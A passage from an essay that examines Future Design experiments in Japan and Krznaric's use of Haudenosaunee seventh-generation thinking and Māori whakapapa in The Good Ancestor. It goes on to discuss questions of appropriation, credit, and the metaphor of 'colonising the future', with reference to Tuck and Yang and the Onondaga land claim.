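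So if Saijo's memory is right, the principle did not give him the central idea, but it did encourage him. He had despaired of people's ability to solve long-term problems, and the Iroquois example moved him because it suggested that some people had solved them. His research group in Osaka renamed itself the Seventh-Generation Study Group, and the subtitle of its 2015 book refers to a society that thinks seven generations ahead. Krznaric is right that there was a connection, though "encouraged by" would be more accurate than "directly inspired by".

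The slides for a 2014 talk, *Future Design* (Saijo, 2014), wrongly attribute to the Great Law of Peace the popular sentence about the seventh generation and skin as thick as pine bark, which does not appear in the written versions of the law. By 2019 Saijo was quoting the real clause about "the unborn of the future Nation", but he still described the Iroquois as having designed and used "such a social mechanism". Their council works differently. Under the Great Law, every chief is expected to keep the unborn in view, and nobody on the council plays a person from the future who bargains with the others. A trial of Future Design therefore tests the effect of taking on such a role and is not direct evidence about how the Haudenosaunee govern themselves.

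### The experiment with students

The first controlled test took place in 2014 at Kochi University of Technology. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, put students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains, with each group representing one generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of two sums of money and decide how to share it. At the start of a chain, option A paid 3,600 yen and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. Every group in a chain could therefore receive 2,700 yen if all of them chose B, but repeatedly choosing A would shrink the payments to nothing.

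In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, while the other five chains had no such member. This person got no extra money and took a share of whatever the group chose. The instructions never mentioned generations or sustainability.

| Groups that chose the sustainable option, B | Without an imaginary future person | With one |
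|---|---|---|
| All groups | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| All three members "prosocial" | 7 of 16 (44%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Other groups | 0 of 9 | 13 of 21 (62%) |

The role also affected people who did not have it. In the groups with an imaginary future person, 54 per cent of the other members ended up favouring option B, compared with 28 per cent of students in the ordinary groups. Discussions in the groups with an imaginary future person also took longer, averaging nearly six minutes compared with three and a half.

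"Prosocial" people tend to want good and equal outcomes for others as well as themselves. The lower rows of the table suggest that the role helps most in groups where at least one member is not prosocial, which would make it useful in ordinary politics. That finding is fragile because it depends on only nine groups without the role, and because the students filled in the prosociality questionnaire after making their decision, so the discussion could have influenced their answers.

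The main result is stronger, but the 60 groups are not independent cases, because each could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Counting by chain leaves only twelve cases, though the difference is still visible. Every chain with an imaginary future person chose B at least twice in five decisions, while three of the five chains without one chose it once or never.

The role of imaginary future person greatly slows the decline in what later groups inherit, but does not stop it. Groups with the role chose B 60 per cent of the time, and only one of the seven chains chose it every time. If the game continued at the same rates, a seventh group would on average find option A worth 1,440 yen in the chains with an imaginary future person, and a loss of 288 yen in the others.

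Kamijo and colleagues warn that Japanese students may have tried to do what their professors seemed to want, which would exaggerate the effect. The students could also see the next "generation" sitting in the waiting room, whereas real descendants are absent and too numerous for a group of three to picture. Still, the experiment tests something close to the act of imagination that Scott Manning Stevens described, and people who have to speak for those who come later seem to choose differently, even when it costs them money.

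### Yahaba and later trials

The best-known use of the method outside the laboratory is in Yahaba, a town in Iwate Prefecture in northern Japan. Ritsuji Yoshioka was already leading workshops for residents there on how to keep their water utility going when Saijo saw them on television in October 2014. Saijo notes that this "was not FD [Future Design] itself". A colleague contacted Yoshioka, and the two sides began working together. The mayor later declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town", and work began on a comprehensive plan.

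As Krznaric describes the method to Henderson and Darmody, organisers divide residents into two groups. One plans as people of today, and the other as people of 2060, wearing ceremonial robes to help them imagine it. He says that the 2060 group systematically produces more radical plans for health care, transport and the environment, and that in several towns it was willing to pay higher water rates when the present-day group was not.

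This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the student experiment. A radical plan may not be good for the people of 2060, and agreeing to a higher bill in a workshop is easier than paying it for twenty years. Yahaba is also an unusual town, because some residents had been discussing the long-term cost of water before anyone asked them to imagine 2060.

Researchers have since applied the method beyond town planning. *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production and consumption* (Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a deliberative experiment on Japanese rice policy that included the perspective of people living in 2050, 25 years or about one generation ahead. The Kochi students bargained for groups who would enter the room within the hour, and even the residents of Yahaba imagined a year that many of their own children will live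 to see. The seventh generation is some 150 years further off than the people of 2050, and these trials do not show whether the effect would extend that far.

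## Appropriation, credit and the language of colonisation

The Haudenosaunee could object to how outsiders adopted seventh-generation thinking even if it helps people in Japan or Britain make better decisions. Appropriation means taking ideas from a people without due credit, context, consent or benefit to them. Krznaric, who comes from Sydney and lives in Oxford, has written a widely read book that draws on Haudenosaunee and Māori ideas. Europeans colonised the peoples he quotes, and he calls short-term thinking a kind of colonisation.

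### What reviewers have said about Krznaric

In the harshest review, *The Good Ancestor: Review*, the New England geologist Elizabeth Anker (2021) calls the book "Eurocentric" and, to a lesser extent, male in outlook. Her examples include a gravestone with a cross, used to illustrate legacy, and a discussion of Earth-centred faith that ignores existing Pagan religions. Her most serious complaint is that Krznaric accuses people of stealing from the future without saying that the rich have been robbing the living poor for hundreds of years. She still calls it "the best book of all" because it makes readers think and act. Her charge of Eurocentrism doesn't take account of the book's main non-European material, the seventh generation and whakapapa, which she doesn't mention.

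In his Oxfam review *How to be a Good Ancestor*, Duncan Green (2020) asks who Krznaric means by "we". If "we" are to redesign politics for the long term, some people have to take power, and they may disagree about what a good ancestor would do. Green also quotes a passage in which Krznaric addresses his accusation "especially" to "those living in wealthy nations", so Krznaric is more aware of the gap between rich and poor than Anker suggests.

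Two South African academics raise milder doubts. The law professor Karin van Marle (2022) says in *Reflections on The Good Ancestor* that the book reads too much like a self-help manual. Gess (2022) in *Interaction with The Good Ancestor* calls the book a product of the intellectual class of a wealthy society, a limit that Krznaric admits early on. Gess doubts that many people in the poorer parts of the global south will read it "by paraffin lamplight", but thinks it could do most good among educated Europeans and Americans, who did much to cause the problem.

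None of these four reviewers accuses Krznaric of appropriation. No detailed version of that charge has turned up elsewhere, nor has a published response to the book from a Haudenosaunee or Māori reviewer, though one may exist. The arguments below are about wider practices and apply to Krznaric only as far as he does the same things.

Chandler and Reid (2020) argue in *Becoming Indigenous* that as the West tries to cope with planetary crises, it increasingly treats Indigenous methods as offering possibilities for the future, and that this has made new kinds of colonial appropriation possible. They are criticising a movement in anthropology. Krznaric also looks to Indigenous peoples for help with a planetary crisis, but that alone is not appropriation, which depends on what he takes and how he takes it.

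### Salk and other good ancestors

Krznaric gets the phrase "good ancestor" from Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine and in a 1977 speech asked, "Are we being good ancestors?" Krznaric told Darmody that the speech was "the first inkling of that concept that I ever came across", and that he found it through the Long Now Foundation. Darmody, not Krznaric, said that Salk coined the term.

Indigenous speakers were using the phrase "good ancestor" before Krznaric's book appeared. Henrietta Mann, a Southern Cheyenne educator, gave an address titled *Being a Good Ancestor* at a gathering on the Coeur d'Alene Nation's land in Idaho on 25 June 2015, the anniversary of the Battle of the Little Bighorn. She began with earlier generations, whose "good resilient ways" had carried her listeners to the present. The published version (Mann, 2015) credits its teachings to traditional Cheyenne knowledge.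 In February 2019, the Anishinaabe campaigner Winona LaDuke gave a lecture in Montana titled "Be The Ancestor Your Descendants Would Be Proud Of", which Austein (2019) introduced for radio in *Winona LaDuke*. LaDuke has also written an essay on being a good ancestor. According to a summary by WECAN International, a women's climate network, the essay uses the example of Standing Rock, the Sioux reservation where thousands gathered in 2016 to oppose an oil pipeline.

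In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte reports that Indigenous people ask each other how to become good ancestors in everyday conversation as well as in academic writing. He also discusses the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan*, which means both ancestor and descendant.

These talks and essays all came after 1977, so they aren't evidence that Indigenous speakers used the English phrase before Salk, or that he borrowed it. People could easily have combined two such ordinary words independently. The idea is older than the phrase, since Lyons traces the chiefs' duty to the unborn back to the Peacemaker.

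Krznaric is therefore right to credit Salk for the phrase as he met it, but it is a problem when readers take Salk, or Krznaric, as the source of the idea. In *Where does the idea of "good ancestry" come from?*, the Canadian campaign group Generation Squeeze thanks Krznaric, whose book "popularized" the idea. The book did popularize it, but that doesn't explain where it came from. Krznaric didn't write that page, but he told Darmody that he had found "quite a few people" using the phrase and named only the anti-racism writer Layla Saad. He could have added Mann or LaDuke in a sentence.

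### Land, kinship and slogans

An idea can lose its meaning even when it is credited correctly. For Doug George-Kanentiio, the seventh-generation principle means looking after Mohawk land and language. Clan mothers can hold a chief to it, but they have no such power over Seventh Generation, a company that sells washing-up liquid and nappies and that Unilever bought in 2016. Shoppers can buy its products without learning that any nation has such a law.

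Admirers of the principle can also leave out the history of colonisation. In a January 2021 post on the MEA Wisdom website, an admirer of Krznaric's book and TED talk wrote that "we've strayed from the Native American ethos" of seven-generation thinking. The word "strayed" implies that the readers' own forebears once followed it. Most of them never did, and some of their governments attacked the institutions that taught it. In 1924, for example, Canada removed the Haudenosaunee chiefs' council at Six Nations of the Grand River from power and set up an elected council in its place.

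Using the principle in business isn't a problem in itself. In *Mark Sevestre*, a video for CPA Ontario, the province's professional body for accountants, the Indigenous investor Mark Sevestre explains sustainability through the principle and calls it "our cultural teachings". He is describing what his own communities believe, and they can tell him if he gets it wrong. The Seventh Generation Fund for Indigenous Peoples, whose board Mann chaired, shares most of its name with the soap company but exists to support Indigenous communities. If a financial adviser with no such connection used the same words to sell a pension, nobody with standing could correct them.

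Whakapapa could lose even more of its meaning when borrowed, because it is a way of placing oneself among particular people, rivers and mountains. The Māori philosopher Krushil Watene explains in *Indigenous philosophy and intergenerational justice* that the word literally means "to place in layers", and that these layers include plants, animals and waterways. Watene starts from a Pacific saying that people walk forwards into the past and backwards into the future, since they can see what has happened but not what is coming.

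From there, Watene argues for a duty to descendants. People who face their ancestors see that earlier generations hoped for a world they would never live in, and that the living now carry those hopes. Looking at the past also makes the living face one another, because their shared history includes injustices that still do harm. They have to repair their relationships with one another and with the natural world before they can build anything better. They then have hopes of their own, which only their descendants can fulfil. Western writers often stress that the unborn are powerless. Watene replies that the living are powerless too, because later people will decide how to remember them and whether to continue their work.

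Māori communities also carry out this duty through institutions. *Kaitiakitanga*, usually translated as guardianship, covers their responsibilities for particular places. When a disease was killing kauri trees in the Waitākere forest near Auckland, the local tribe, Te Kawerau ā Maki, placed a *rāhui* on the forest, restricting access so that it could recover. A 2014 law gave legal rights to another forest, Te Urewera, partly to strengthen its connection with the Tūhoe people.

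Watene treats repairing the damage that the living have done to one another as essential to whakapapa. Krznaric's account of whakapapa omits this repair, and it includes no community with the authority to close a forest. He discusses racism and slavery elsewhere, so he isn't indifferent to repair.

The political theorist Christine Winter (2017), writing from a Māori background in *EJ Series part 1*, raises a difficulty for the philosophy that Krznaric puts beside Indigenous ideas. She describes time as a spiral in which she is at once a descendant, a living person and an ancestor, and she wants theorists to think of generations as living together, not "in competitive sequences". On that view, caring for descendants is part of who a person is rather than a sacrifice for strangers. Krznaric's Scales sets the living against the unborn, which is what Winter objects to.

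Winter's account doesn't remove every conflict between generations. Someone still has to give up a walk in the forest now so that there will be kauri later, and Watene accepts that a *rāhui* can burden the community that imposes it. But people who regard their descendants as part of themselves may be much more willing to make such sacrifices. This is a good reason for Krznaric's use of whakapapa as motivation, and it should also make him wary of combining whakapapa with the Scales.

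Whyte objects on historical grounds, pointing out that colonisation has already put many Indigenous peoples through collapsing ecosystems, forced relocation and the loss of species they depended on. In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States moved some Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, forcing them to live in a different climate. Many books and films nevertheless present climate change as a disaster that will end a stable world. Whyte reports the view that Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia, while many of their non-Indigenous allies live in a world that their own ancestors might have fantasised about.

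This makes "good ancestor" a more uncomfortable phrase than it first seems. Settlers who took land and left it to their children were generous ancestors from the children's point of view. Darmody asked Krznaric whether colonial explorers thought they were being good ancestors by enriching their own nations. He called it a "brilliant and difficult question" and answered that people need to think beyond their own nation's descendants. His answer rules out future conquests, but it doesn't address what people should do about the proceeds they inherited from past ones.

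### Terra nullius and tempus nullius

Krznaric says he thinks of the future in colonial terms partly because he grew up in Australia. He told Henderson that the British took the continent under "a legal doctrine now known as terra nullius", meaning nobody's land, despite the claims of the people living there. The words "now known as" are careful, since historians generally agree that officials in 1788 did not use the Latin phrase. Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine in the 1992 Mabo case and held that Indigenous land rights could survive British annexation, though not where governments had since sold the land outright.

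Krznaric says that rich societies now treat the future as *tempus nullius*, nobody's time, dumping ecological damage and nuclear waste there as if it were a distant colony without people. He proposes to "decolonise the future" through an "anti-colonial, intergenerational liberation struggle" that would give future generations rights and a voice.

The comparison is partly sound, because in both cases powerful people ignore others who will bear the consequences. But terra nullius was false because Aboriginal people were already there. Nobody lives in the year 2200 yet, so the mistake about the future is to act as if nobody ever will. Colonised peoples could also fight, negotiate and go to court, while the unborn depend entirely on others to speak for them.

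Krznaric's comparison with Australia also uses the wrong kind of colonialism. Tuck and Yang (2012), in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, distinguish settler colonialism, in which colonisers come to stay and make the land their own, from external colonialism, in which they extract resources to build wealth elsewhere. Australia is a case of settler colonialism. People alive today cannot settle in the twenty-third century, but they can use up its resources from a distance, so external colonialism is the better comparison.

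The distinction matters because Tuck and Yang think decolonisation takes a different form in each case. Where settlers have stayed, they say, it must mean giving back Indigenous land, "all of the land, and not just symbolically". They wrote about education, after noticing conference speakers call on people to "decolonize our schools" without mentioning Indigenous peoples or their struggles for sovereignty. When the word can refer to any worthwhile reform, people can feel they are taking part in decolonisation even though no land is returned. Tuck and Yang call such habits "settler moves to innocence", because they relieve settlers' guilt without requiring them to give anything up. They describe the easy adoption of the word as "yet another form of settler appropriation".

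Krznaric's slogan is a clear example of the metaphor Tuck and Yang reject. In it, the colonisers are everyone now alive in a rich country, including Aboriginal Australians, and the people to be liberated are everyone's descendants, including the settlers'. He also told Darmody that the anti-colonial movements of the twentieth century often fought with guns, but that this struggle "will be fought with ideas". Tuck and Yang's list of moves includes "conscientization", which they think lets a change of consciousness stand in for the return of land.

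His conversation with Darmody shows both the appeal of the metaphor and its danger. Darmody, whose ancestors were colonisers, said the idea of colonising the future made her feel "personally motivated and affronted". She then began a question with "if we're not into being colonisers anymore", as though colonisation were over. Krznaric replied that "the struggle against terra nullius still goes on" alongside the one against tempus nullius.

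With that answer, Krznaric avoids the worst fault that Tuck and Yang describe, using the word and forgetting the people. He doesn't answer their main objection, because he doesn't say what his readers must do about the struggle over land, and the steps he then recommends concern only the future.

Tuck and Yang define decolonisation more strictly than some other scholars who write about colonised peoples' ideas. Winter wants to decolonise theories of justice, and Watene hopes to help decolonise philosophy. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o called his 1986 book on African languages *Decolonising the Mind*. The word can therefore apply to more than a transfer of land. But these writers use it for what colonisers did to colonised peoples, such as shutting their thought out of universities or their languages out of schools. Krznaric applies it to a different wrong, harm to people who live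 later. He could drop the word without weakening his argument, because Parfit's Arrow already explains why that harm is wrong.

### Invitations to adopt the principle

The best reply to the charge of appropriation is that many Indigenous speakers want outsiders to learn from them. In 1977, the year of Salk's speech, a Haudenosaunee delegation that included Lyons took papers to a conference at the United Nations in Geneva. The papers later appeared as *A Basic Call to Consciousness*, which addresses the Western world and urges people everywhere to extend the idea of liberation to nature. In 2008, Lyons gave a university audience in Arizona practical advice on thinking about the seventh generation.

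Others have made the invitation more explicit. The Indigenous Foundation's *Seven Generations Principle* asks general readers to imagine letting it guide "every decision we made in our personal lives and communities", and applies it to friendships and healing as well as the environment. *What Kind of Ancestor Do You Want to Be?* (2021), edited by Hausdoerffer, Hecht and colleagues, including Melissa K. Nelson, who is Anishinaabe and Métis, puts a similar question to readers of every background. LaDuke's essay, as WECAN International summarises it, treats Standing Rock as a state of mind as well as a place, so outsiders aren't the only people who apply local ideas elsewhere.

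Leaving out Indigenous ideas would also invite criticism. In a draft paper, *Post Hegemonic Futures*, Winter objects to theorists who draw only on Western thought and present the result as a universal framework. Watene considers the recognition of Indigenous philosophies a matter of justice. If Krznaric had relied only on Parfit and Rawls, he would have avoided the charge of appropriation but deserved criticism for excluding Indigenous thought.

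But an invitation to use an idea doesn't permit every use of it. The sentence from Lyons that Krznaric showed the Irish assembly describes a duty "given us as chiefs" and contains no invitation for others to take it on. Some invitations also come with claims attached. The Geneva papers included a demand for recognition of Haudenosaunee sovereignty. Edge Effects magazine's introduction to *We Are the Seventh Generation*, its interview with LaDuke, says that all Americans "would do well to adopt Seventh Generation thinking", but its example is the Ojibwe leaders who signed treaties to keep a link with their land. An American who adopts the thinking but ignores the treaties accepts only the easier part of that invitation. The main treaties in Wisconsin date from 1837 to 1854, so the seventh generation is alive now, and it is still defending its treaty rights against a proposed mine.

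One nation also can't give permission on another's behalf. Lyons can speak for Onondaga teaching, but not for the Lakota or the Māori. When Krznaric attributes the principle to Native Americans in general, readers can't tell which nation's invitation he is accepting.

What people owe when they use Indigenous ideas should depend on how much they take and what they gain. Researchers who work with Māori knowledge owe a great deal. McAllister, Hikuroa and Macinnis-Ng (2023), in *Connecting Science to Indigenous Knowledge*, support using it alongside science, provided that the engagement with Indigenous peoples is "respectful, reciprocal, and meaningful". Somebody who quotes a public talk owes much less, mainly the speaker's name and nation and an accurate account of what the speaker meant. Krznaric's Irish slides give the name and nation. A sentence on the clan mothers' power to remove a chief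 would also have told his audience what makes the duty binding.

A popular author falls between the two. Anker wished someone outside Krznaric's social circle had read the manuscript, and a Māori reader would be the obvious choice for the passages on whakapapa. Companies that use the principle as a brand owe the most, because they profit from the name. They should ask Haudenosaunee communities before using it and share some of the profit with them.

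Authors can also tell readers what the people they quote are asking for now. IISD's *Our Responsibility to The Seventh Generation* takes its title from the principle and discusses how policies and institutions have marginalised Indigenous peoples. Krznaric could similarly describe the land claim of Lyons's own nation, the Onondaga. In 2005 the Onondaga asked a US federal court to declare that New York State had illegally taken about 2.5 million acres of their land. They did not ask to evict anyone, so their demand was much smaller than Tuck and Yang's. The courts dismissed the case, largely because so much time had passed and many other people had come to rely on owning the land. In 2022 the state and federal governments agreed to the return of about 1,000 of those acres.

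If Krznaric's readers accept the Arrow as a reason not to harm people who will live in two hundred years, they can't easily dismiss the Onondaga claim just because the harm began two hundred years ago.
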